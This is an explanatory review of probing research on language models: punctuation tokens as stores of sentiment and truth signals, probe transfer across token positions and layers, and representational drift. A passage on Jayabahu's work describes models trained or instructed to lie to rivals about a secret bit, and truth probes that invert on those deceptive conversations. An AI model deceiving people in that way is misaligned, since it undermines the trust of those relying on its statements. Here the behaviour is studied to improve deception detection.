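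Commas matter more in a task with two people. In these stories, one character hates parties and avoids them, another loves parties and joins them, and both receive an invitation to a gala. The model has to predict whether one of them feels "excited" or "nervous". Pythia-2.8B was the smallest model that could do this, and it appears to work in three steps:

1. Attention heads copy the sentiment of a clause such as "John hates parties" to the comma that follows it.
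2. Other heads copy it from that comma to the repeated name near the end of the story and to the word "feels".
3. Later heads copy it from there to the final token, where the model makes its prediction.

The evidence is most direct for the second and third steps, because the researchers identified the heads involved. One head in layer 12 does most of the copying from the comma to the name and "feels". Their analysis of the heads that write to the comma is less detailed.

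Heavy attention to a comma doesn't show that the comma stores anything, because models often attend heavily to tokens that contribute little, known as attention sinks. The researchers therefore weighted each head's attention by the size of the vector it copies, then tested the commas by patching.

An attention head has an attention pattern, which determines how much it takes from each earlier token, and a value vector for each token, which is the information it copies. Tigges and colleagues replaced the value vectors with those from a story in which the characters' preferences were reversed. They froze the attention patterns so that the replacement could not change which tokens the model attended to. They then measured how much the logit difference changed, which is the gap between the model's scores for the two possible answers.

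Replacing the values for the whole clause, including the comma, lowered the logit difference by 75%. Replacing only the words before the comma lowered it by 38%, and replacing only the commas lowered it by 37%. These two effects add up to the full one, which suggests that about half of the information the model takes from the clause comes through the comma and the other half directly from the words. The two routes depend on partly different heads.

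The effect of patching punctuation, relative to patching the words before it, changes with distance from the preference. The researchers ended each preference with a full stop ("John loves parties."), inserted irrelevant sentences about hats and bicycles after it, and compared the effect of patching the full stops with that of patching the words before them. The last column is calculated from their ratios and assumes that the two effects add up, as they did for the commas.

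| Irrelevant tokens after each preference | Effect of full stops divided by effect of words | Full stops' share of the combined effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 39% |
| 18 | 0.92 | 48% |
| 22 | 1.15 | 53% |

With 22 extra tokens, the full stops matter 15% more than the words. The ratio doesn't show whether the full stops became more important or the words less so, and the test covers only one model and one kind of story. Still, the steady rise suggests that a probe at the full stop is a better choice in longer texts.

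### Removing sentiment from the commas in film reviews

In the stories, every clause that expresses a preference ends at a punctuation mark, but commas in real film reviews are placed less regularly. To test whether commas still matter in these reviews, Tigges and colleagues added "Review Sentiment:" to the end of each Treebank review and checked whether Pythia-2.8B gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative". They kept only the reviews that the model classified correctly and that had at least one comma, so accuracy before any intervention was 100%.

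| Intervention | Fall in logit difference | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the DAS sentiment direction from every token | 71% | 38 points |
| Remove it from commas only | 18% | 18 points |
| Replace each comma's whole activation with the average for commas | 17% | 19 points |
| Remove random directions from every token | less than 1% | less than 1 point |

The paper's abstract reports the first two accuracy results as 76% and 36%. Guessing between two possible answers gives 50% accuracy, so the model starts 50 points above chance. Removing the direction everywhere lowers accuracy by 38 points, or 76% of those 50, and removing it from commas lowers accuracy by 18 points, or 36%. The 36% is a share of the full 50 points, not of the 76%.

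Dividing 18 by 38 gives 47%, the basis for the abstract's statement that commas account for nearly half of the effect. The share is smaller when measured by logit difference, where 18 is about a quarter of 71. The two measures differ because accuracy changes only when an answer flips. A borderline review can flip after a small loss of signal, while a clear-cut one can lose most of its signal and still be classified correctly. A quarter is probably the better estimate of how much of the sentiment signal passes through the commas. That is still substantial, since the researchers did not select reviews for having commas at the end of emotional phrases.

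Because the experiment starts with reviews that the model gets right, any disturbance can only lower accuracy. This isn't a serious problem, since removing random directions had almost no effect. A greater concern is that DAS chooses its direction for its effect on the output, and the researchers warn that it may overfit. But replacing the whole activation at each comma, which doesn't depend on DAS, lowered accuracy by almost the same number of points. Most of what commas contribute to this task therefore seems to lie along the sentiment direction.

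The DAS direction was found using adjectives, so its effect at commas is also a first sign that a direction can work at more than one kind of token. This effect is evidence about how the model uses the direction, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of a frozen probe moved from adjectives to commas.

### Truth at the full stop

Marks and Tegmark found a similar pattern for truth. They gave LLaMA-2 models two statements about cities, each labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third for the model to label. The third statement placed either Chicago or Toronto in Canada. They copied one activation at a time from the true Toronto version into the false Chicago version and measured how far the model's answer moved towards TRUE.

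In LLaMA-2-13B, three groups of activations had a large effect. The first, at the city's name, probably encodes which city it is. The second was at the end of the prompt, where the model is already preparing its answer. The third was at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. Because these two tokens end the statement, they can hold information about all of it, and Marks and Tegmark suggest that they store whether the statement is true.

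Patching a whole activation can't confirm this, since the activation may also contain the city's name or other details, so a second experiment changed only one direction. The researchers trained difference-in-means probes on statements about cities and their negations. They added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of false statements about Spanish words, and subtracted it for true ones. They scored the effect so that 0 means no change and 1 means the model treats a false statement exactly as it treats a true one, or the reverse. In LLaMA-2-13B, the scores were 0.85 for making false statements look true and 0.97 for the reverse. Logistic regression directions from the same data scored only 0.33 and 0.52.

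The direction may not represent truth alone. A difference-in-means direction trained to separate likely from unlikely text, with no true or false statements, scored 0.70 and 0.54. In the Spanish dataset, true statements are nearly always more probable than false ones, so the test can't fully separate truth from probability.

Storage at the full stop also depends on the model and the kind of statement. The 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models stored information there for both cities and Spanish words, while LLaMA-2-70B did so only for cities. Adding and subtracting the truth direction still changed the 70B model's answers about Spanish words, with scores of 0.81 and 0.95. The intervention may have worked through the last word of the statement instead of the full stop, or the model may respond to a truth signal at the full stop even if it doesn't normally store one there.

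### What a shared full stop keeps out of a probe

Reading at the full stop also helps keep a probe from separating statements by their last word alone. A probe that reads the last word of "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." can tell them apart just by distinguishing "star" from "planet". Marks and Tegmark ran into this problem when they plotted activations at the last word. The main axes sometimes grouped statements by that word, so those ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

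When both sentences end with a full stop, they have the same last token. Before the first layer, the activation there is only the vector for a full stop, so the probe gives every statement the same score. AUROC counts ties as half, so it is exactly 0.5. Any higher AUROC at a later layer must come from information that attention has brought to the full stop.

Vicidomini measured the effect of the full stop, using pairs of statements in which only the answer word differs. With a full stop, AUROC before the first layer was 0.500. Without it, AUROC averaged 0.534 across six models, ranging from 0.480 to 0.549. The effect is small, but it appears before the model has computed anything, so it can't come from the model evaluating whether the statement is true.

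The full stop had a greater effect on the apparent structure of the truth signal. Vicidomini compared a single truth axis, the main direction of the differences within pairs, with a logistic regression probe that can use any combination of directions. The probe's AUROC was on average 0.094 higher than the axis's with the full stop, but only 0.016 higher without it. In one model, the axis did slightly better when the full stop was left out. Someone who omitted the full stop could have concluded that truth lies along one direction in nearly every model.

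Vicidomini attributes this to the answer word, which supposedly occupies a single direction in the space of token vectors. That explanation seems incomplete, because the dataset contains many answer words, whose vectors point in different directions. A smaller gap could also mean that the single axis improved or that the full probe got worse. Whatever the cause, the choice of token changed the conclusion.

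Probing at the shared full stop removes the answer word's direct contribution, but attention heads can still copy the word's identity there along with information about truth, and a probe in a later layer could use both. Testing on answer words that never appear in training would help rule out reliance on the word's identity.

### Large differences between models

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, tested how much three models depend on punctuation when they reason. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer "true", "false" or "unknown" to questions about short sets of facts and rules, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" The models reached 93% to 96% accuracy.

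At each layer, the researchers set some activations to zero. They called punctuation necessary at that layer if accuracy collapsed when they zeroed the full stops and question marks, and sufficient if accuracy stayed high when they zeroed everything else.

| Model | Layers where punctuation is sufficient | Layers where it is both necessary and sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7 to 11 | 5 of 12 |
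| DeepSeek | First and last | 1 of 24 (the first) |
| Gemma | 12, 15 and 17 | None |

Much of the GPT-2 result comes from the question mark, which makes it less striking. In the example above, the question mark is the last token of the prompt. If the model gives its answer there, the last layers will depend on that token whether or not punctuation has a special role. Full stops were necessary in layers 0 to 4, but keeping only the full stops in those layers was not enough.

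Zeroing is also a severe intervention, since a zero vector is unlike any vector the model normally processes. In layer 4 of GPT-2, accuracy was high when only the question mark was left intact, but fell as the researchers restored more of the other tokens while keeping the full stops at zero. Restoring information should not normally make a model worse, so some of these effects probably come from disrupting the computation. Tigges and colleagues used a gentler intervention, replacing a comma's activation with the average comma activation.

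Swapping real activations gives better evidence about full stops. Chauhan and colleagues took the activation of the full stop after "Ben is purple", copied it to the full stop after "Dave is nice" in another prompt, and asked whether Ben was purple. DeepSeek answered as if the prompt had contained the fact about Ben in about 60% of cases when the swap was at layer 4, and in about 20% at other layers. GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4. In both models, swapping the activations of the sentence's words worked well in the earliest layers but had lost much of its effect by layer 4. This is consistent with information moving from the words to the full stop around layer 4. In Gemma, swapping the full stop's activation had almost no effect at any layer.

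It isn't clear why the models differ. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that models with longer context windows, which can take in more text at once, rely less on full stops. They rank Gemma's window as the longest, but their own comparison lists 16,000 tokens for DeepSeek and 8,000 for Gemma. They also suggest that Gemma may differ because it learned partly by imitating a larger model. Another possible cause is that the researchers fine-tuned all of GPT-2's weights but trained only a small set of added weights for the other two models, which may have left those models less specialised for the task.

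A probe can find one kind of information at Gemma's full stops even though the model barely uses them for a different task. Vicidomini trained truth probes at the full stop in 14 models from six families, and at each model's best layer they beat chance, with AUROCs from 0.644 to 0.903. Gemma-2-2B, which appears to be the same base model that Chauhan and colleagues fine-tuned, scored 0.875. Another Gemma model also stores information on a token that has no meaning of its own. When Gilg and colleagues patched the much larger Gemma-3-27B, they found that its choice between two tasks passes through the token that ends the user's turn.

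Researchers who want a probe to read information that the model uses should run a patching test on their own model and texts before placing the probe at the full stop.

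## Moving a probe between token positions

A probe moved to another token position is applied to a different residual stream, not a later version of the one it was trained on. It can therefore fail there even if the model encodes the property along the same direction at both positions.

### What changes with the token

A token's residual stream starts from that token's embedding. Activations at two full stops therefore share something that doesn't depend on the sentences before them, and so do activations at two occurrences of "Canada". If the average activation is μ at the training position and μ′ at the new one, moving a linear probe with weight vector w changes its average score by w·(μ′ − μ).

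This shift often varies between examples because the last word differs from sentence to sentence, and a varying shift can lower AUROC as well as accuracy. Suppose half the test examples end in a full stop and half in a noun. Within each half, true statements score 2 units higher on average than false ones, and each class has a standard deviation of 1, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. If the examples ending in a noun score 4 units higher on average than those ending in a full stop, the overall AUROC falls to 0.73, because false statements ending in a noun usually score higher than true ones ending in a full stop. Subtracting each half's average score restores the AUROC to 0.92, provided that true and false statements are equally common in both halves.

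### Before the claim is complete

A new position may also come before the word that makes the sentence true or false. "The city of Riga is in Latvia" and "The city of Riga is in Estonia" are identical through the word "in", so the activations on those words are identical too. Any probe, even one retrained at that position, gives both sentences the same score there.

A truth probe can produce confident outputs at words that come before a statement has claimed anything. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, applied probes trained at the last token to the earlier words of a statement, and the probes produced confident outputs at "the", "city" and "of".

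They also measured the effect across 16 models and three sets of statements, about cities, medicines and word meanings. They scored each probe first at the last token alone, then on the whole statement, taking the class with the highest score at any token. Three common kinds of true-or-false probe did moderately well at the last token and substantially worse on whole statements.

A shifted average could cause both problems. Suppose a probe's scores at the full stop average +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, with a standard deviation of 1, while its scores at "city" average +3 whatever comes next. A logistic regression probe fitted at the full stop would typically give the statement a 99.8% probability of being true at "city". That score would usually be the highest in the sentence, so it would also determine the verdict on the whole statement.

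Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad address this by training on every token. A first classifier finds the tokens that best distinguish one class of statement from the others. The researchers then label a token as positive only if it scores highly and belongs to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia". All other tokens count as negative, so the final probe learns to give low scores to words like "city". This probe performed about equally well on last tokens and on whole statements.

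The method also adds a third class for statements that are neither true nor false, such as claims about invented cities. But a three-class probe trained only on last tokens still performed worse on whole statements, so the third class alone doesn't solve the problem. The statements are short, and each has a known completing word, which would be harder to find in ordinary prose.

A probe can score above chance before the deciding word if the earlier text helps predict the label. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Klassert, 2026) trained probes to predict whether programs written by four models would pass their tests. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, probes at the first token of the response had AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.86, before the model had written any code. The probes probably detect how hard a problem is for the model. They can't have memorised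 which problems the model fails, because Klassert kept all attempts at a problem in the same data split.

Probes at the last token of the code scored 0.85 to 0.90, but some of that score may also reflect how difficult the problem is. Testing whether a probe can rank several attempts at the same problem would control for difficulty.

### From a verdict to the end of an answer

*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) tested frozen probes at a second position. Three small models answered trivia questions, and the researchers appended "True" or "False" to each answer. They trained probes at the appended word to detect whether it was the right verdict. The positive examples were "True" after a correct answer and "False" after a wrong one, and the negative examples were the two mismatched combinations. All four combinations were equally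 common, so neither the answer nor the appended word alone could predict the label.

The researchers then left out the appended word and used the same probes on the answer's last token to separate correct answers from wrong ones. Each table cell gives the AUROC on validation data at the appended word, then the AUROC on test data at the answer's last token. "n.s." means not significantly above chance.

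| Probe | Gemma-2-2b | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network (nonlinear) | 0.814 → 0.703 | 0.763 → n.s. | 0.792 → n.s. |
| Logistic regression | 0.728 → 0.639 | 0.625 → n.s. | 0.652 → n.s. |
| Difference in means, corrected for covariance | 0.767 → 0.587 | 0.656 → 0.558 | 0.696 → n.s. |
| Difference in means | 0.657 → n.s. | 0.552 → 0.561 | 0.541 → n.s. |

The first numbers are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the validation data to choose each probe's layer. On test data at the appended word, Gemma's nonlinear probe scored 0.759 and kept 78% of its margin above chance after the move, just short of the 80% required for a transfer band. The covariance-corrected probe also moved to the appended word, where it scored 0.711 and kept only 41% of its margin.

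After the move, the nonlinear probe beat the best linear probe by 0.064 on Gemma but failed on Llama, where two linear probes scored about 0.56. Gemma's logistic regression probe did worse than the covariance-corrected probe at the appended word but better after the move. This fits earlier evidence that covariance correction makes probes transfer less well, but the plain difference-in-means probe, which has no such correction, failed on Gemma.

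The "n.s." entries are hard to interpret. To count as significant, a probe's AUROC had to be higher than those from all 1,000 versions of the test with shuffled labels. With test sets of this size, an AUROC below about 0.55 could fail. The test was also one-sided, so a probe that ranked the answers backwards would get the same "n.s." as one that ranked them at random.

The way the researchers defined the label makes a reversal possible. Let c be +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and let t be +1 for "True" and −1 for "False". The probes learned to predict the product c·t, but there is no t at the end of the answer. If a probe detects whether the latest words fit the facts encoded in the model, it could work at both positions. If it detects c and t separately and multiplies them, its output at the end of the answer depends on whether the probe happens to respond to the last word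 more as it does to "True" or to "False". Bhandari and colleagues leave open whether their nonlinear probes multiply c and t this way.

### Probes trained at random positions

A probe trained on many token positions might depend less on any one of them. To test this, Klassert picked one random token from each program's response, within a window that ended at the last token, and made a new random draw from the same window for the test data. The probes were ensembles of decision trees, so they could also use nonlinear patterns. The table shows AUROCs on LiveCodeBench, with two fixed positions for comparison.

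| Tokens used for training and testing | Qwen3-Coder | GPT-OSS-20B | Nemotron 3 Nano | Olmo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token of the code | 0.880 | 0.860 | 0.829 | 0.843 |
| Last token of the code | 0.903 | 0.861 | 0.891 | 0.854 |
| Random, final 0.1% of the response | 0.905 | 0.855 | 0.862 | 0.844 |
| Random, final 5% | 0.852 | 0.798 | 0.813 | 0.797 |
| Random, final 25% | 0.835 | 0.743 | 0.744 | 0.769 |
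| Random, anywhere from the start of the code | 0.820 | 0.721 | 0.744 | 0.771 |

Most of the loss occurs by the time the window covers a quarter of the response. Klassert concludes that information about correctness is spread over many positions and that probes can tolerate some variation in position. On a harder benchmark, the widest window gave AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.61.

A lack of information at early tokens doesn't fully explain the loss. For all four models, a probe trained only at the first token of the code did better than one trained on tokens from the whole program, even though the first token's activation reflects the least code. Part of the loss probably comes from mixing brackets, variable names and line breaks, which each have a different average activation. Tokens in the middle of a program may also carry less information than those at either end, and the experiment doesn't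 separate these explanations.

These results show that one probe can work at many positions if its training data includes them, but not how well a probe trained at one position would work at another. To measure that, researchers would need to train a probe at one fixed position, such as the last token of the code, and test the frozen probe at each of the others.

### Naming positions by role

Researchers often identify a token by counting back from the end of the prompt. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, warns that this breaks down between model families, because each has its own chat template, the fixed text that marks where a turn begins and ends. The standard Llama 3 and Gemma templates give these positions when the prompt ends just before the model's reply:

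| Token | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Marker that closes the user's turn | −5 | −5 |
| Marker that opens the assistant's header | −4 | −3 |
| Name of the assistant's role | −3 | −2 |
| Final line break | −1 | −1 |

The third token from the end (position −3) is the role name in Llama 3 and an opening marker in Gemma, so someone who compared the two models at that position could mistake a difference between tokens for a difference between models.

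It is safer to define each position by its role, such as "the marker that closes the user's turn" or "the full stop after the second statement", and have the code search for it in every prompt. Printing the token the code finds in each of a few dozen prompts catches most mistakes. Full stops need particular care because many tokenizers merge a full stop with a following quotation mark or line break into a single token, which has a different starting vector from a full stop alone.

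A small error in token position may do little harm. In Gemma-3-27B, for example, late-layer preference probes from three tokens near the turn boundary agreed closely. But such an error can also change a study's conclusion. Jayabahu studied a game in which a model should tell a secret bit (0 or 1) to an ally and the opposite to a rival. Jayabahu trained truth probes on conversations with allies and tested them on conversations with rivals, comparing models trained through rewards to deceive rivals with models only instructed to do so, in pairs that behaved alike. At the last token of the prompt, the probes inverted completely on rivals for both kinds of model (AUROC 0.000). Three tokens before the answer, the inversion was weaker in the reward-trained models.

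### Inversion in Othello-GPT

The clearest case of below-chance transfer between positions comes from a model trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs, and a move can flip the opponent's discs to the other colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, now known as Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from the moves so far, with each move as one token. Nonlinear probes recovered the state of the board from the model's activations, but linear probes for black, white and empty squares did poorly.

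Neel Nanda found the reason in March 2023. One neuron responded to a white disc on one square and a black disc on another, but only on every other move. On the moves in between, it responded to the same squares with the colours swapped. Nanda then trained one linear probe on positions where Black was about to move and another on positions where White was. Both were almost perfectly accurate, and their directions were nearly opposite. A probe trained on one player's turns worked fairly well on the other's once Nanda flipped its output.

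The model represents each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. A probe trained to separate black from white on Black's turns therefore learns the direction for "mine".

| Disc | Player to move | What the model represents | Output of a probe trained on Black's turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | Mine | Black (correct) |
| White | Black | Yours | White (correct) |
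| Black | White | Yours | White (wrong) |
| White | White | Mine | Black (wrong) |

Let s be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let p be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The model stores s·p, which represents "mine", along a fixed direction. Since s·p equals s on Black's turns and −s on White's, a probe for s with an AUROC of 0.99 on one player's turns should have an AUROC of about 0.01 on the other's. When Nanda moved a probe from layer 6 to layer 4 without changing position, it still worked well.

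Training a linear probe on both players' turns at once cancels the colour signal. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports that linear probes for black, white and empty were about 75% accurate at nearly every layer. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would score close to that, at 73%, because about 53% of the squares are full on average over a game. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy.

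The model uses these directions to predict moves. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to its activations changed its predicted moves to fit the altered board, with an average of 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 for its original predictions.

Nonlinear probes probably succeeded at predicting black and white labels because they can combine "mine" with information about whose turn it is. Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, trained linear probes that read the turn from a replication of the model with more than 99% accuracy. Adding the direction for "black to play" after layer 1 changed the model's representation of the board over the next few layers to fit the new player, though with some mistakes.

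Baldwin also points out that odd and even moves don't always belong to different players, because a player with no legal move has to pass and the other player then moves twice in a row. Labels based on odd and even moves are then reversed until the next pass. Labels should follow the player to move instead.

A transfer matrix for black-against-white probes over successive moves would look like a chessboard, with high scores two moves apart and inverted scores one move apart, so the transfer band would be only one token wide. If the labels were "mine" and "yours" instead, the same activations should give a wide band.

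The truth probes in Jayabahu's game may have inverted for a similar reason. The secret bit and the answer the model should give are identical with an ally and opposite with a rival, so a probe trained only on allies can learn either one. One version of Gemma-2-9B lied to rivals every time, and truth probes trained on allies averaged an AUROC of 0.006 on rivals at the last layer. Probes trained on both allies and rivals reached 1.000. They had about twice as many training examples, and because the prompt stated the bit outright, they may have read a copy of it. Their success still shows that the information was present at the token where the first probes inverted.

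### Telling the causes apart

When a probe fails at a new position, the first step is to train another one there, using the same texts and labels. If the new probe performs at chance, the information is probably missing or not linearly readable, and a nonlinear probe can help tell which. If the new probe works, the next step is to re-centre the old one, separately for each kind of token if the position contains several. The last step is to compare the two probes' directions, allowing for sampling error, as when comparing layers.

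| New probe | Old probe after re-centring | Cosine similarity | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| At chance | At chance | Mostly noise | Missing information |
| Works | Works | High | Shifted averages |
| Works | At chance | Near 0 | A changed code, or two probes that detect different things |
| Works | Ranks the classes backwards | Near −1 | A reversed relation between the label and the direction |

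A high cosine similarity with a poor score after re-centring would suggest that the scatter has grown or the class difference has shrunk. If the cosine is near −1, a further test is needed to see whether different labels make the two directions agree. In Othello-GPT, replacing "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours" does this, which shows that the encoding hasn't changed between the positions.

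Retraining can also create a difference that isn't in the activations. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 differently worded sets of instructions for the game. A frozen probe trained on allies under one wording had AUROCs of 0.875 to 1.000 on rivals under the other 14. Probes retrained for each wording ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. Under one wording, both the frozen and retrained probes were perfect on new conversations with allies, but on the same set of conversations with rivals, the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the retrained probe scored 0.080. The same thing could happen when a probe is retrained at another position if two properties always coincide in the training data, so the training data should include cases where they differ.

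Frozen probes aren't always more reliable. When Jayabahu moved frozen probes to a version of the game where the model had to work out the bit for itself, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while retrained probes reached 1.000. Reporting both scores lets readers see such disagreements.

The trivia experiment allows only the first of these steps. Bhandari and colleagues also trained nonlinear probes at the end of the answer. These reached a test AUROC of 0.752 on Llama-3.2-3B, so missing information can't explain why the moved nonlinear probe failed on that model. On Qwen2.5-3B, the probes trained there reached only 0.615, so a moved probe had much less information to detect. The comparison is rough because these probes came from different layers and learned to predict correctness directly. Answers end in many different words, so shifted averages could still account for some of the drop on Llama.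 Re-centring by type of word would test this. Comparing directions would require linear probes at both positions, because a nonlinear probe has no single direction.

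## What wide and narrow transfer bands say about representational drift

Narrow and wide transfer bands are both ambiguous evidence of representational drift. A probe with a narrow band stops working a few layers from its training layer. The cause may be drift, meaning that the model still holds the information but represents it differently. The information itself may also have changed, or the probe may be a poor estimate of the intended direction. Even when drift is real, a single probe can't show whether the model changed how it represents one property or shifted the whole residual stream.

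### Explanations for narrow and wide bands

Each explanation makes a further prediction, which the band alone doesn't test.

| Band | Explanation | What else we would expect |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | The whole residual stream changes its coordinates | Probes for unrelated properties fail at the same layers |
| Narrow | The model rewrites this property alone | Probes for other properties keep working |
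| Narrow | The content changes | The old probe works again with labels that match the new content |
| Narrow | The probe is noisy | Two halves of the training data give different directions at the same layer |
| Wide | The code is stable | The band survives controls for wording |
| Wide | The probe detects a surface feature of the text | Word counts predict the labels about as well |
| Wide | The model carries the information along without using it | Changing the information at later layers doesn't affect the output |

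A sentiment probe trained at layer 10 might fail at layer 20 because the layers in between rotated the entire space. In that case, probes for truth or grammatical number should fail there too, and nothing may have happened to sentiment in particular. If the model moved only the sentiment direction, the other probes should still work. The probe's output can also change while the sentiment direction stays fixed, because the content itself has changed. For example, "doubt" in "Don't doubt it" can become positive along the same direction. Comparing it with a matched sentence without the negation would reveal this.

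### How far directions turn as a concept forms

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) has the broadest measurements of how concept directions turn across layers. It covers 17 concepts, including sentiment, negation and deception, in 29 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each concept has about 250 pairs of passages on the same topic, one that expresses the concept and one meant not to. Henry computed the difference-in-means direction at the last token in every layer, then compared the directions at the start and end of each "formation region".

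*The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) defines these regions using a curve that measures how far apart the two classes are at each layer, relative to their spread. Each region contains one peak of the curve, and the low points between peaks are the boundaries. The regions cover the whole network, and each pair of concept and model has 2.21 of them on average, so a typical region is about 12 layers wide.

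Across the 493 combinations of concept and model, the mean cosine between the concept directions at the start and end of a region was 0.285. The cosine was below 0.5 in 91.5% of combinations and below 0.1 in 15.4%. If scatter is equal in every direction, a probe moved across a region with a cosine of 0.285 keeps 28.5% of the separation that a probe trained at the other end would get. If the probe trained there has a d′ of 3 and an AUROC of 0.98, the moved probe would have an AUROC of about 0.73. This is a prediction, because Henry compared directions and didn't score frozen probes.

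To check for noise, Henry split the passages in half and estimated each direction twice at the same layer. In seven models, the two estimates had a mean cosine of 0.970. However, this noise floor comes from the peak of each region, where the classes are furthest apart, and directions at the start of a region are noisier. If the estimation errors at two layers are independent, the expected cosine between the estimates is

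true cosine × √(s₁s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the cosines between repeated estimates at each layer. For an unchanged direction to produce 0.285 when s₂ is 0.970, s₁ would have to be about 0.08. Directions at the start of a region would then be almost pure noise. That is plausible for the first layers of a network but unlikely as an average over all regions, so most of the gap probably reflects real turning.

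The exact figure of 0.285 means less, because it depends on how Henry's method divides the network. Directions have more layers over which to turn in wider regions, and the cosine correlates with region width at −0.53. Counting every region equally, instead of averaging within each combination first, raises the mean to 0.342. The region boundaries are also unstable. In a check on eight models, two halves of the data gave the same first layer after a region only 55.2% of the time. The largest turn at a single layer hardly depends on region width. It averaged 0.38, measured as one minus the cosine, so directions at neighbouring layers have a cosine of about 0.62 where they turn fastest.

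Henry also takes the absolute value of every cosine, reasoning that the sign only reflects which class is called positive. But the labels are the same at both layers, so the sign affects transfer. A cosine of −0.285 would give the moved probe in the example an AUROC of 0.27 instead of 0.73, and the published figures don't show which case applies.

### No special settling point

Henry originally proposed that a concept's direction turns within a region and settles at the end, which would make the layer just after the region a good place to take a probe. To test this, Henry erased that direction from the activations just after each region and measured how well the two classes were still separated at the model's last layer. In 341 of 493 combinations (69.2%), erasing the direction just after the region removed more of the separation than erasing it at the region's peak.

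The comparison favours later layers, because erasing a direction late leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild the concept. Henry therefore ran a control that matched each chosen layer with another at a similar depth. The chosen layers did better than their matches in 53.3% of combinations, which is indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.456). The second version of the study withdraws the first version's claim of a large advantage over layers of similar depth. That claim came from a test that compared erasing the direction at several layers with erasing it at one, usually shallower, layer.

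The directions also keep turning after the end of a region, where they supposedly settle. The mean cosine between directions at a region's last layer and the next layer was 0.828, excluding regions that end at the model's final layer. The study is good evidence that directions turn a great deal, but it gives no reason to expect a wide transfer band to begin at the end of a region.

### Random groups of texts drift too

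Henry's results don't show whether the turning has anything to do with the concepts, and a control in Gangloff (2026), *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, suggests that much of it may not. Gangloff built vectors for mathematical concepts such as rings, trees and proof by induction in four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each vector is the average last-token activation over 35 to 90 short texts about the concept, minus the average over all concepts.

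A concept's vectors at adjacent layers had a cosine of 0.88 to 0.90, and the similarity decayed over about 10 or 11 layers. Gangloff then made 20 pseudo-concepts, each from 90 texts drawn at random from the whole collection. Their vectors represent no concept, yet they drifted at the same rate. Gangloff concludes that the drift is a property of the residual stream, not of the concepts.

Drift that shrinks the cosine by a factor of 0.9 at each layer would be enough to produce Henry's average, since the cosine would fall to 0.28 after 12 layers, about the width of a typical formation region. The match is rough, because the models and texts differ and Henry's fastest turns are much sharper than a cosine of 0.88 implies. Even so, a low cosine across a region is weak evidence that the model was rewriting that particular concept. Running pseudo-concepts through Henry's models would show how much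 turning this drift leaves unexplained.

In Gangloff's models, the relations between concepts barely changed from layer to layer. If the vectors for "ring" and "field" were similar at one layer, they were usually similar at others, even though both had changed direction. Across all pairs of concepts, the similarities at different layers correlated at 0.98 to 0.99. We would expect this if one transformation moves all the vectors together.

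Gangloff tested this by fitting a rotation-like map between two layers on 75% of the concepts and using it to predict the vectors of the remaining 25%.

| Distance between layers | Cosine without the map | Cosine with the map |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.87–0.96 | 0.94–0.98 |
| Four layers | 0.58–0.79 | 0.79–0.91 |

The map improved the predictions in all four models. If the ends of these ranges belong to the same models, it closed about half of the gap between the cosine and 1. The remaining gap could come from concept-specific change, noise or error in the map.

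The similarities between layers also formed three blocks, with boundaries at about 25% and 70% of the depth in all four models. If shared drift sets the width of a transfer band, the bands of frozen probes for most concepts should end near these boundaries. The late preference block in Gemma-3-27B starts at about 42% of the depth, which matches neither boundary, but a different model may have different blocks. Comparing several unrelated properties within one model would be a better test.

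### Shared noise and limited reliability

Gangloff warns that using the same texts at every layer can exaggerate these results. If many of the texts about rings happen to end with a formula, this quirk becomes part of the ring vector at both layers and makes the two vectors more alike. A map can also carry the quirk between layers along with the concept. The effect can be strong, since the pseudo-concept vectors consist entirely of such quirks and still have cosines of 0.88 to 0.90.

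Shared noise probably doesn't fully explain the map's success. Suppose noise makes up 30% of a vector's squared length and the map reproduces it perfectly. A cosine of 0.79 for the whole vector then implies a cosine of (0.79 − 0.30)/0.70 = 0.70 for the concept itself, and the upper figure of 0.91 implies 0.87. The map would still predict most of the concept's direction, though less well than the published figures suggest.

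Limited reliability has the opposite effect and can make drift look larger than it is. Estimates of a concept's vector from separate halves of its texts have a cosine of only about 0.70 in the middle layers. If each layer's estimate came from different texts, a cosine of 0.70 between layers could therefore occur without any drift. A fairer comparison would estimate the vector from one half of the texts at the first layer and the other half at the second, then compare their cosine with the cosine between halves at a single layer.

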